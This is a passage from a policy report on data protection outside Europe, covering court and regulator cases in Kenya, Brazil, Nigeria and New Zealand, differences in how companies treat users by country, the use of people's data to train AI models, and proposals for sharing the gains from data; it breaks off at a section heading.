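- The digital trade chapter does not apply to information that the government holds, or that others hold on its behalf. This would protect hospital records but not data from a private fitness app.
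- A state may restrict data for a legitimate public policy purpose, if the restriction is no greater than the purpose requires. A trade panel would decide whether the rule met that test.
- A special exception lets New Zealand treat Māori more favourably in order to honour the Treaty of Waitangi, unless it does so to discriminate unjustifiably or to restrict trade in disguise. The other side could argue that a storage rule for all companies is not favourable treatment of anyone.

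In its 2021 report the Tribunal found that the risks to Māori were significant. It held that by relying on exceptions, the Crown had failed in its duty to actively protect Māori interests and had therefore breached the Treaty's principles. The Tribunal can generally only make recommendations, so New Zealand remained in the agreement.

Mitchell and Samlidis disagree with the Tribunal. They examined the agreements of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States and concluded that all four governments had kept enough freedom to protect Indigenous data. They think the Tribunal gave undue weight to political and other considerations beyond the treaty text. Mitchell discloses that he was an expert witness for New Zealand's trade ministry in the case. His role is a reason to read the argument with care, but the agreements do contain the exceptions it relies on.

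Both sides can be right, because they answer different questions. A lawyer asks whether New Zealand would win a dispute, while the Tribunal also had to consider whether the risk of losing one would deter a government from passing the rule. Officials who see a 30% chance of defeat may drop a proposal that was probably lawful, and nobody would record that they had done so.

Even if the exceptions were better drafted, only a state could invoke them in a trade dispute. If New Zealand's government decided not to protect Māori data, or dropped the defence partway through to settle a disagreement about dairy exports, Māori could not argue the case themselves.

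## What courts and regulators outside Europe have done with data law

Kenya's Data Protection Act, like the GDPR, gives its rights to individuals. Kenyan judges have still used it to halt projects that affected hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and regulators in Nigeria and Brazil have used similar laws against large technology companies. These cases are the best evidence that a data law modeled on Europe's can protect people in the Global South, though they are weaker evidence that it gives communities a say.

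### Kenya's health agreement with the United States

On 4 December 2025 Kenya became the first country to sign a health agreement under President Trump's "America First" aid policy. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years for work on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and other diseases, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million. Kenya would also give American officials access to data from its national health systems.

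The two governments negotiated in private. Munga and Mosero write in *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (2026) that affected communities, civil society and oversight bodies had no chance to comment on the terms. The Kenyan government published the data-sharing agreement four days after the signing, by which time there had been a public outcry.

The health agreement between Kenya and the United States included safeguards. Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya* reports that data sharing would run for seven years, mostly through dashboards showing grouped figures. American officials could use the data only for the agreed health programmes, and Kenya could cut off access if the United States reduced its funding. Shirley Genga, in JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US*, wrote that Kenyan law would prevail if it conflicted with American law.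 She thought the basic safeguards were arguably adequate, although the agreement did not address AI's ability to identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026), in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, were less reassured. The agreement ruled out sharing data about individuals only "to the maximum extent practical", and they saw no clear way for Kenya to check what the United States did with the data. In their view, Kenya risked owning the data without controlling it. Their objection is a good answer to Genga's point about Kenyan law, because a clause that gives Kenyan law priority helps only if somebody discovers a breach and a Kenyan court can act on it. The Consumer Federation of Kenya argued that no Kenyan court could recall the data once it had left the country, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S.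 health funding deal* (2026).

The federation sued within a week of the signing. On 10 December a High Court judge suspended the agreement, but only insofar as it allowed health data to be shared. Okiya Omtatah, a senator and veteran litigant, brought a second case that also covered public spending and the role of parliament. In that case, the High Court of Kenya's *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (2025), another judge froze the whole agreement on 19 December. He reasoned that a breach of rights cannot be reversed, so a judgment that came after one would be pointless.

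Nation's *KMPDU, HIV lobby groups lose bid* reports that the doctors' union and networks of people living with HIV, whose members' data was at stake, asked the court to lift the freeze. The union warned that medicines would run out across the country for at least three months. The HIV networks said their members' health and survival depended on the programmes, and asked for at least the life-saving parts to continue. The court said it had no power to change the order because the government had already begun an appeal, but it let both groups join the case.

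The consumer federation then tried to drop its petition. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that litigates constitutional cases, objected, and the judge refused to let the federation withdraw, allAfrica reports. She held that a petition filed in the public interest does not belong only to the person who filed it.

On 12 May 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted the freeze on the agreement, according to Capital FM, and gave its reasons in October. The judges thought patients might die if the programmes stopped, and the government said about 1.4 million relied on them. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional.

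On 8 December 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi declared both the agreement and its data-sharing annex void with immediate effect. The government had failed to provide the public participation that Article 10 of the constitution requires, according to KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026). KELIN is a Kenyan health-rights group that Maleche runs.

The government argued that it would mostly share anonymous, grouped data. This is a strong defence under a law like the GDPR, which does not cover anonymous data. Mensah (2026), in *Kenya court declares $2.5bn US health deal unconstitutional*, reports that Nyaundi rejected this argument because the agreement also allowed personal information to be shared in some circumstances, so the data protection laws applied. She added that health data is a national strategic asset, which the government could not hand to a foreign state without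 public oversight. That idea comes from Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023, and the GDPR has no equivalent.

So the agreement fell mainly because of Kenya's constitution. Data protection law gave the claimants an argument and helped defeat the claim that anonymisation resolved every concern, but the outcome might have been the same without it. The claimants would have had a weaker case in a country that had copied the GDPR but had no constitutional duty to involve the public.

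Kenya's data regulator did little to help residents either. According to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*, a senior health official said the Data Protection Commissioner had approved the deal before it was signed. After the judgment, the commissioner's office joined the Attorney General in asking for a 30-day delay, which the judge refused. The government wanted the time for talks with Washington and parliament, so the request doesn't prove that the regulator favoured the deal. But residents who expected an independent regulator to challenge the state had to rely on a consumer group and a senator instead.

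The judgment protects everyone in Kenya's health records, so the claimants did well on coverage. The remedy was slower, as the agreement was in force for almost seven months between the two courts' orders, and Kenya may be unable to recover any data it shared in that time. On control, a new agreement would need public participation, which gives Kenyans a chance to be heard but no veto. Reuters' *Kenyan court suspends health pact with US to hear data privacy case* (2025) quotes the consumer federation's demand that decisions based on the data be "public, auditable and jointly supervised", with consumer representatives taking part. The reported orders include no such requirement.

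The dispute over the freeze also shows how hard it is to say what "the community" wants. A woman who takes HIV medicine has more to lose than most people, both if a foreign government learns her diagnosis and if the clinic closes. The litigation set her interest in privacy against her interest in treatment, although an agreement with better safeguards could have served both.

### Worldcoin in Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia

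Worldcoin, now called World, is a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and gives them cryptocurrency and a digital identity meant to prove that they are human. In Kenya the cryptocurrency was worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans, about a quarter of the project's users worldwide, registered within a week of the launch in 2023. Munga and Mosero give a lower figure, around 300,000.

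Kenyan authorities reacted quickly to Worldcoin at first. In August 2023 the High Court ordered the project to stop processing new biometric data while a complaint by the data commissioner was pending, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* reports that the chief prosecutor closed the criminal investigation without charges.

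The Katiba Institute had meanwhile started its own case in the High Court of Kenya, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). It sued the companies behind the project and named the data commissioner as a respondent. Its main argument relied on section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing begins. Like Article 35 of the GDPR, section 31 places this duty on the controller whether or not any data subject complains.

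On 5 May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili found that Worldcoin had carried out no adequate assessment and had offered a financial inducement in place of informed consent. Digital Policy Alert's *High Court in Nairobi ordered Worldcoin to delete biometric data* adds that the project had collected data without a valid registration. Aburili prohibited further collection on those terms and gave the project seven days to delete the biometric data under the commissioner's supervision. According to RegTech Africa, the commissioner's office later said that the company had erased all the iris scans and related identifiers from 2023.

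This is the clearest success of the four cases. One organisation obtained an order that protected every Kenyan scanned by an Orb, including people who never knew the collection was unlawful. If each person had needed to request deletion individually, most of the data would probably still exist. The decisive rule was a duty that the project had ignored. An outsider could enforce it because Article 22 of Kenya's constitution allows anyone to go to court in the public interest or on behalf of a group. Under the GDPR, whether an outsider can do this depends on national law.

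A fine would have been a poor substitute for deletion. Kenya's regulator can fine anyone at most 5 million shillings, or about 14 shillings for each of the 350,000 people. The project had offered them 7,000 shillings each in cryptocurrency, about 2.45 billion shillings in total, and the maximum fine would have added 0.2% to that total.

Brazil's data protection authority dealt with the payment more directly. In January 2025 it ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project, to stop offering cryptocurrency or any other reward for iris scans, though Brazilians could still agree to unpaid scans. Brazilian law, like the GDPR, requires consent to be free, and the authority thought a payment could distort the decision, especially for people who badly needed the money. The company appealed, but in March the authority upheld its order and set a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each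 day that the company disobeyed.

Indonesia's communications ministry suspended the project's registration in May 2025, mainly under rules other than data protection law. One local operator had not registered as a provider of electronic services, and the project had been using another company's registration. Indonesia had passed a data protection law in 2022, modelled partly on the GDPR, but had not yet set up the separate agency that the law calls for. As in Kenya, new users could no longer sign up. The suspension shows little about data protection law, however, because the ministry could have suspended an unregistered food delivery app on the same grounds.

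A serious objection to what Kenya and Brazil did is that a judge or regulator who rules that poor people cannot freely consent when they are paid is deciding for them. Fifty dollars is a lot of money to many Kenyans, the queues suggest that people wanted it, and richer people trade their data for discounts every day. The reply is that people can't judge a bargain when nobody has assessed the risks, and an iris, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak. This justifies requiring a risk assessment. It is a weaker reason to ban payment altogether, and the Kenyan order leaves some doubt about whether a better informed project could pay people at all.

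The people in the queues were protected as data subjects but had no part in deciding what form that protection should take. Nobody asked them whether they wanted an end to the project, an explanation of it or more money.

### Nigeria and Meta

Nigeria has imposed much larger penalties. The most important came in July 2024, when its competition and consumer regulator fined WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, $220 million. The regulator began investigating in 2021, after WhatsApp changed its privacy policy, and worked with the data protection authorities. It found that the companies had shared Nigerians' data without proper consent, abused their dominant position and treated Nigerians worse than users in Europe. It relied on the 2018 competition law and on the data protection rules of 2019, which came before the present Act.

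The regulator also ordered Meta to stop sharing WhatsApp users' data with its other companies and with third parties until users actively agreed, and to restore Nigerians' power to decide for themselves how their data is used. Meta disputed the findings and appealed. In April 2025 a specialist tribunal upheld the fine and gave the company 60 days to pay.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission imposed the second penalty in February 2025, ordering Meta to pay $32.8 million and make eight changes to its practices. A civil society group had complained about advertising based on people's behaviour. The commission found that Meta had not obtained explicit consent for this advertising, had processed data about people who didn't use its services, had sent data abroad unlawfully and had failed to file a compulsory audit. The finding about non-users matters because they never see a consent form and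 so cannot refuse.

Meta challenged that order in the Federal High Court and warned in legal papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. Millions of small traders there find customers on these services, so the threat put pressure on the government as well as the regulators. The competition regulator dismissed the threat as an attempt to turn the public against the case. In October 2025, Meta and the data protection commission told the court they had agreed to settle.

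A settlement helps a regulator with few lawyers because it brings in money sooner, avoids the risk of losing and may secure changes that a company would otherwise fight for years. But it leaves no judgment, so other African regulators can't cite a Nigerian court on whether behavioural advertising needs explicit consent. Users who object to the terms can't appeal either, because they weren't parties to the settlement.

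Nigeria's law clearly covered its residents, and regulators acted for all of them. The penalties were payable to the state, so users whose data Meta had misused gained better terms at most, and communities had no part in the settlement. The larger fine was nearly seven times the smaller one and depended heavily on competition law. A government that wants to protect a whole population from a dominant company may do better with several laws than with a data protection law alone.

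### Kenya's digital identity card

Kenya's courts first used the impact assessment rule against the government. In early 2019, officials registered about 38 million people, with fingerprints and photographs, for a national identity system called Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". The Data Protection Act came into force in November 2019, after the registration, and a year later the government announced that it would start issuing cards.

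The system particularly worried Kenya's Nubians, whose ancestors came from Sudan as soldiers in the British colonial army. Officials had long put Nubians through extra vetting before issuing them identity papers. If people needed those papers to get the new number, and the new number to get public services, those without papers would lose more than before. The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights bodies sued. In January 2020 three judges prohibited the collection of DNA and GPS locations but allowed the rest to go ahead if the state first adopted a proper legal framework. The judges recognised the risk that some Kenyans would be excluded.

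The Katiba Institute and the constitutional scholar Yash Pal Ghai brought the next case, under section 31. The government argued that the Act could not apply to data it had collected before the Act existed. In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah disagreed, because the Act gives effect to a right to privacy that had been in the constitution since 2010. He quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the government to carry out an impact assessment first.

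The judgment is impressive evidence of what the European model can do. A rule much like Article 35 of the GDPR stopped a government programme that covered most of the population, and two applicants were enough to enforce it. If the judge had accepted the government's argument about dates, the rule would have been easy to avoid for every database older than the Act.

A new government dropped Huduma Namba and introduced a similar system, Maisha Namba, in 2023. The University of Copenhagen's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that the High Court halted that system too, again because there was no impact assessment. The Katiba Institute and the Nubian Rights Forum were among the challengers. The ministry had lost on the same point two years earlier, and evidently it had either not learned to do the assessment in advance or decided that it could accept losing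 again. The pause did not last, and officials were issuing the new cards in 2024.

The assessment is also of limited use to the Nubians. Section 31 requires a controller to describe the risks and, if they are high, to consult the data commissioner, but it doesn't require the controller to consult a community. A controller could carefully assess the system, note that it might exclude Nubians, propose a helpline and still issue the cards. The Nubians' main complaint was about unequal access to citizenship papers, which data protection law addresses only indirectly. Their organisation was able to take the case to court, which most communities don't manage to do, but it gained no role in running the system.

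### Cases brought by Indigenous peoples

None of these claimants was an Indigenous people acting collectively. No Indigenous people appears to have won a court case in its own name under a general data protection law. The Havasupai relied on other law, and the Māori claim about trade rules was based on the Treaty of Waitangi. Such a case may have gone unnoticed, because lower courts in many countries don't publish their decisions and regulators often keep complaints confidential. But if the individual rights in these laws worked well for peoples, there would probably be a well-known example by now.

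In the closest case, a Māori organisation in New Zealand used privacy rules to obtain data. In 2021 Māori were less likely than other New Zealanders to have received a Covid-19 vaccine. The Whānau Ora Commissioning Agency, a Māori body that funds health and social services, asked the Ministry of Health for the contact details of unvaccinated Māori so that its partners could visit them. The ministry refused most of the request on privacy grounds.

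New Zealand's health privacy code lets an agency disclose information without consent to reduce a serious threat to public health. In November 2021, the High Court held that the Ministry of Health had misapplied this exception and should have considered the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi. It ordered the ministry to decide again within three working days. The ministry still withheld much of the requested data, and in December the court sent the decision back a second time.

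In this case, a data law helped an Indigenous organisation gain access to data, which is one part of Indigenous data sovereignty. The access came through an exception to individual consent, so a Māori patient who didn't want a visit had no veto. The agency is a service provider, not a tribal government, so the case did not decide who may speak for Māori about their data. The outcome probably depended on the Treaty. An Indigenous people in Brazil or Kenya could point to a similar exception in its own country's law, but the court would have no such treaty to use in interpreting that exception.

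### Staff and fines

Each of these cases took money, lawyers and years of work. Maleche and colleagues want Kenya's data commissioner to examine and approve agreements like the one with the United States, and say that the office would need more resources to do it. The gap between regulators is easiest to see in what they may charge a company that breaks the law:

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Kenya | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower |
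| Nigeria | For the most important organisations, ₦10 million or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher |
| Brazil | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per breach |
| GDPR | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Because of the word "lower" in the Kenyan rule, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined at most $39,000 in Kenya, compared with up to $400 million under the GDPR. A Kenyan fine would not deter such a company, which is one reason the important Kenyan cases ended in orders to stop or delete rather than fines.

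Staff numbers are harder to compare, because Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads investigations of most large technology companies for the whole EU. In 2024 it had about 250 staff and a budget of about €28 million. That is one staff member for roughly every 21,000 Irish residents, but only one for every 1.8 million of the EU's 450 million people. In September 2025 Brazil turned its data protection authority into a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts. Those posts alone amount to one for every million residents.

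Nigeria's data protection commission gets part of its income from the registration and audit fees that organisations pay. This makes it less dependent on ministers, but it also gives the commission a reason to focus on whether organisations file paperwork on time, which does not by itself protect people.

Announced fines can also be far larger than the amounts collected. Ireland has announced more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected only about €20 million, or 0.5%. The Irish regulator can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and companies appeal against the large ones. Nigeria's total of more than $250 million against Meta calls for the same caution, particularly as one of the two cases ended in a settlement. Brazil's first fine under its data protection law, in 2023, was R$14,400, or about $3,000, against a small telemarketing firm. A small fine that a company pays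 may change more behaviour than a huge one that stays in the courts for a decade, though $3,000 is unlikely to deter companies in other industries.

### Why the famous cases are not typical

This evidence has a selection problem, because people hear about a case only after somebody has noticed a breach, found a lawyer, sued and got a result worth reporting. Suppose companies and ministries in one country break data law 200 times in a year. The people affected notice 40 of the breaches, and lawyers take 5 to court and win 4. Anyone who follows the news will see a success rate of 80%, but the courts have remedied only 2% of the breaches.

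Nobody knows the real figures for Kenya, but its ordinary cases look different from the Worldcoin case. In September 2023 the data commissioner announced penalties against a digital lender that had misused borrowers' contacts, a school that had posted pupils' pictures, and a Nairobi bar that had published a customer's photograph. The three penalties came to about 9.4 million shillings, or $64,000. These decisions matter to the people concerned, but they deal with individual complaints about identifiable people and have little to do with the power of foreign companies or the state over a community.

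The countries in the famous cases are not typical either. Kenya has a constitution that lets almost anyone sue in the public interest, judges who are willing to rule against the government, and the Katiba Institute, which took part in all three of the Kenyan disputes above. Those disputes provide much of the best evidence for GDPR-style law in Africa, and no similar cases would follow if the institute lost its funding. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, which gives Meta a strong reason to stay, but the company might leave a country of two million that announced the same fine.

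Mensah reports that the United States had signed 36 of the health agreements by the end of October 2026, 25 of them with African countries. Kenya's court struck down one of the 36. Munga and Mosero note that most of the African signatories have data protection laws and that the agreements follow a standard template, so the same legal arguments should be available elsewhere. But Semafor predicted that several African leaders, particularly in countries with weaker data laws, would face little meaningful pushback.

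Countries have also resisted outside court. Zimbabwe rejected its agreement because of the data terms. Zambian negotiators questioned a demand for up to 25 years of data in return for 5 years of aid. According to the announcement of Senegal's agreement, the United States would get no access to private patient data and Senegalese law would continue to apply. Munga and Mosero read this as a sign that Washington was already adjusting its template. If they are right, the Kenyan litigation may have helped people in countries where nobody sued, a benefit that would not be included in a count of court victories.

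To find out how well these laws work in general, researchers would need to start from breaches or complaints rather than judgments. They could, for example, take 500 complaints at random from a regulator's files and record how many led to a decision, how long each took and whether the company obeyed. Even this would leave out people who never complained, such as a herder who doesn't know that an app is selling his location.

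## How companies treat people outside Europe, and who gains from their data

People who never complain to a regulator have whatever protection a company chooses to give them. If the Brussels effect works as its theorists expect, companies will often give them European protection. Some companies have done so, but Facebook did the opposite a month before the GDPR took effect.

### Terms of service in 2018

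Until 2018, all Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. In April of that year, Reuters reported that Facebook would move its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to a contract with the American parent. The change affected about 1.5 billion people, roughly 80% of those with Irish contracts. The 370 million users in Europe stayed with the Irish company.

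The GDPR can apply to companies in the EU wherever their users live. A Facebook user in Lagos with an Irish contract would therefore have had a good case for complaining to the Irish regulator, but with an American contract she would have struggled to show that the GDPR applied to her. Facebook replied that it offered everyone the same privacy controls and settings, and that it needed separate European terms because EU law required specific wording. But she could have the same settings as a European user and still have nobody to complain to if Facebook ignored her choices, and Nigeria did not have its own data protection rules until a year later.

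Microsoft, by contrast, said in May 2018 that it would extend the GDPR's main rights, including the rights to see, correct and delete personal data, to its consumers worldwide. A year later it reported that more than 18 million people had used its privacy tools, 6.7 million of them in the United States. Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services rather than advertising, so the promise cost it less than it would have cost Facebook. But LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, moved its users outside Europe to American terms in spring 2018.

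Broader studies also have mixed results. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR took effect and six months after. Websites reduced their connections to outside technology companies, many of which collect data about visitors, even when the GDPR did not bind them. But *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law* (2022), Jens Frankenreiter's study of the privacy policies of American online services, found that many treated European users differently from American ones. Companies seem more willing to change their technology for all users than to promise them all the same rights.

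### Apps and websites by country

*A Large-scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps* (2022) is the most detailed comparison of apps across countries. Kumar, Virkud and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried to download 5,684 popular Android apps in each of 26 countries and compared the files and privacy policies they got.

Some apps did treat people differently depending on the country:

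- 127 apps asked for different permissions, and 49 of these asked some countries' users for extra permissions that Google classes as dangerous, such as access to location or contacts.
- 118 apps contained more advertising trackers in some countries than in others.
- 103 apps had different privacy policies, and 71 apps promised GDPR rights only in the EU or Californian rights only in the United States.

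Each of the three groups is only about 2% of the sample, so most popular apps were probably much the same everywhere. The differences don't split simply between rich and poor countries. Bahrain, Tunisia and Canada had the most extra dangerous permissions, while Iran and Ukraine had the most extra trackers. It was much more common for an app to be unavailable altogether. About 65% of the apps were missing in at least one country, usually because the developer had chosen not to offer them there.

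An important limit of the study is that an app's file doesn't show what the company does with data on its own servers. A company could sell the data of users in one country but not another, even if they all install identical software.

For *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023), Rasaii and colleagues visited 10,000 popular websites from several parts of the world and found that cookie banners were 56% more common when they visited from inside the EU. Visitors elsewhere are therefore less likely to be given a choice about cookies, although a missing banner doesn't prove that a site tracks them more.

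Companies can also close a gap by lowering the European standard. In April 2024, WhatsApp lowered its minimum age in Europe from 16 to 13, the age it already used in most other places.

### Meta's AI training

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, trains AI models on adults' public posts, photos and comments. People's options for responding have depended on where they live.

In 2024 Meta told people in the EU that it planned to train AI on their data, and gave them a form for objecting. It paused the plan in June at the Irish regulator's request, after the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta began training in May 2025, days after a court in Cologne refused to stop it, and said it would honour every objection.

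In Brazil, Meta started training AI on users' personal data without a clear notice or an easy way to object. In July 2024 the data protection authority ordered it to stop or be fined R$50,000 a day. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out data from under-18s.

In September 2024 a Meta executive, Melinda Claybaugh, told an Australian Senate inquiry that the company had used Australians' public posts going back to 2007. Australians had no way to object other than making their posts private. She said Europeans could object because of the law there.

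This is close to an experiment, since the company and its use of data were the same but the law differed. Australia is richer than Brazil, but Brazilians got a right to object because Brazil had a law similar to the GDPR and a regulator willing to apply it. The comparison supports defenders of the European model, but it counts against the idea that companies will extend the model's protections to countries that haven't adopted it.

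The gap between how companies treat Europeans and people elsewhere persisted into 2026. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements they see in most of the world, but initially not in the EU, Britain or South Korea. It also agreed to give EU users a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026, under an EU competition law. Nigeria's competition regulator had already fined Meta, partly for treating Nigerians worse than Europeans.

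Even in Europe, people can object only for themselves. If a language has 10,000 speakers on Facebook and 9,000 of them object, Meta can still train on the public posts of the other 1,000. Objecting also doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

### The data colonialism argument

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, see such practices as part of something much larger. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019) they call it "data colonialism". The argument has three premises:

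1. Companies take data about people's lives without their real consent.
2. The value of that data gathers elsewhere, in the hands of a few companies.
3. This continues historical colonialism, which treated land, labour and resources as free for the taking.

Couldry and Mejias apply the thesis beyond the Global South. They argue that companies appropriate the lives of people in Texas as well as Tanzania, and that China is a centre of the new colonialism alongside the United States.

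### Did people consent?

The claim about consent is easiest to check for languages, because some developers have disclosed what data they used. OpenAI's paper on Whisper, a speech recognition model from 2022, lists 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 hours of Hawaiian among 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Māori language workers objected that nobody had asked their people. The language labels are unreliable, however. OpenAI found that most of its supposed Welsh recordings were English speech that software had mislabelled, and some of the Māori recordings may be mislabelled too.

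For a 2023 project, Meta used recorded readings of the New Testament in more than 1,100 languages, with about 32 hours per language. The researchers consulted Christian ethicists about whether scripture was too sacred for machine learning, but that question did not cover whether speakers of those languages agreed to the use.

The project also had a useful result, as Meta released models that could transcribe many languages earlier systems did not support. APC and Derechos Digitales' *EMRTD study on "Artificial Intelligence, Cultural Rights and the Right to Development"*, a submission by two digital rights groups, argues that AI can help endangered languages, but that it depends on material scraped from local cultures and rarely gives them anything in return. The submission offers no figures for the second claim, which would be hard to measure.

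Defenders of the companies reply that users get valuable services in exchange for their data. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, ran choice experiments with nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries to measure how much they valued digital services. They estimated that the services were worth about $2.5 trillion a year, or 6% of the countries' combined GDP, and that poorer people gained more relative to their income. These findings are serious evidence against the claim that users get nothing. But a trader in Accra who values Facebook highly may not have agreed to every later use of her photographs, and an elder whose recorded voice trained a model may never have used the company's services.

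The premise about consent is well supported for AI training, where even European law lets companies rely on legitimate interests rather than consent. It is weaker for services that people use willingly and could leave, though leaving is hard when their customers and relatives all use the same app.

### Where the value goes

AI computing is concentrated in a few countries. The South Centre's *Input to CSTD Inter-Sessional Panel Meeting on Data Governance for Development* (2026) cites estimates that one advanced economy has 45% of the world's working data centres and that two countries, almost certainly the United States and China, have 90% of the computing power built specifically for AI. Model development is similarly concentrated. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

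Anita Gurumurthy, who runs IT for Change and sits on the UN's data governance working group, writes in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (2026) that data from public services and daily life in the Global South flows to a few Northern companies, which have the computers and capital to turn it into products. The companies then sell the products back to the countries the data came from.

The location of a data centre doesn't reliably show who profits from it, though. Ireland has many data centres, but much of the profit belongs to American shareholders. Europe also does badly in these figures, so they don't divide the world neatly into North and South.

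Advertising revenue complicates the picture further. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned these amounts per user:

| Region | Revenue per user |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | $68.44 |
| Europe | $23.14 |
| Asia-Pacific | $5.52 |
| Rest of the world | $4.50 |

Facebook earned about 15 times as much per user in the United States and Canada as in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Most of the money comes from rich consumers. If Facebook had paid users in the poorest group a tenth of what it earned from them, each would have received 45 cents for the quarter. At that rate, a country with 50 million users could have collected $22.5 million, which is enough to run a data regulator but too little to change an economy.

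Revenue per user doesn't measure how much data contributes to an AI model, and there is no reliable way to measure that. All the posts in a language may be worth a considerable amount together, even though one person's posts are worth almost nothing. AI infrastructure and ownership are concentrated outside the Global South, but nobody knows how much of their value came from data about the Global South.

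Local companies and governments misuse data too, as in the cases of Kenya's digital lender and India's land records. Couldry and Mejias's theory can cover such cases, since former colonies had local elites who profited from colonial rule. But the theory becomes less informative for a community in dispute with its own ministry as it is stretched to cover more cases.

### Is it colonialism?

The most common objection to calling data collection colonialism is that colonialism killed and enslaved people, and terms of service do neither. Couldry and Mejias reply that their comparison is about taking resources on a large scale, not about the level of violence. They liken terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud to Indigenous people who couldn't understand it, before taking their land.

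Comparing Facebook's terms to the *Requerimiento* is useful for understanding consent, but it is misleading in most other ways. People who refused the *Requerimiento* faced war, while people who refuse Facebook's terms lose access to Facebook. People also still have their data after a company copies it, whereas a people that loses its land can no longer farm it. This difference is smaller for secret or sacred knowledge, which loses part of its value to a people once outsiders have it.

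For Indigenous peoples, the link to colonialism can be direct. Norway's old censuses helped the state assimilate the Sámi, and many archives of Indigenous speech date from periods when speakers had little power to refuse. A model trained on such an archive uses material that colonial institutions collected. A teenager's holiday photographs in Copenhagen have no such history, so calling both cases colonialism hides a difference that matters for deciding who should get data back.

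It may be unfair for companies to profit from a people's language without asking or paying them, so there is a case for sharing the gains whether or not the practice resembles the conquest of Peru.

### No share of the profits in EU law

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires companies to share what they earn from data. The GDPR provides compensation only when its rules are breached, so a company that obeys the law and makes €1 billion from personal data owes the data subjects nothing. The right to data portability lets people take a copy of some of their data elsewhere, but it doesn't give them a share of the income. The AI Act leaves any payment for training content to copyright law.

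European regulators treat data protection as a fundamental right and resist describing personal data as a commodity, partly because poor people would be under the most pressure to sell. Brazil's ban on paying for iris scans rests on a similar worry. But this principle works better for a patient's diagnosis than for a language. Companies still profit from data when regulators refuse to put a price on it, and they keep all of the profit.

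Copyright does produce payments for those who can use it. The South Centre points to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay American authors, and says that rightsholders in developing countries can't easily get similar remedies. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The contrast is fair, although the settlement was about pirated copies of books and did not establish that companies must pay for training data. It paid about $3,000 per book and covered only books with a timely American copyright registration, so an oral story from the Amazon could not have qualified.

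### Two proposals for sharing the gains

The South Centre's *Inputs to UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels* (2026) proposes that the UN group consider mandatory benefit-sharing when companies move data across borders and make money from it. It also calls for restitution when companies that sell data break the rules. As a first step, it suggests mapping how money is made from developing countries' data, because many governments don't know where the data goes or who sells it.

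IT for Change's *Submission to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance* (Gurumurthy, 2025) proposes giving data subjects a right to share in the profits from their data and to help govern it. Governments would tax uses of data that bring private profit but little public benefit, and could force companies to share datasets that serve the public interest. The submission also commends the Nwulite Obodo licence for African language data, under which users from outside Africa and other developing countries owe the dataset's owners royalties or other benefits. Such a licence could work well for a university that wants a clean dataset, but it does little against a company that scrapes the same recordings from a website without accepting the terms.

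A tax would be easier to run than a profit share, because nobody would need to trace a model's earnings to particular people, but the revenue would go to the treasury. In the submissions that Gurumurthy summarises, Iran and the campaign group Derechos Digitales both reject a purely individual approach to data. Iran concludes that collective data belongs to the country's whole population and stresses state sovereignty. Derechos Digitales wants guarantees for Indigenous communities, including a right to prior consultation. A benefit-sharing rule that doesn't choose between these positions will probably favour the state, since states would write it.

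Others at the UN think such schemes address the wrong problem. Canada wants strong protection for personal data without undue limits on moving it abroad, and the International Chamber of Commerce argues that countries can keep control of data while letting it flow. Finland wants individuals to control their data and expects this to make competition fairer. The concern about cost is reasonable, because a charge on every transfer could hurt a small exporter in Nairobi more than a large American company. Some trade agreements might also prevent such schemes. But none of these positions offers anything to a people whose language has already been used to train a model.

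### The Cali Fund

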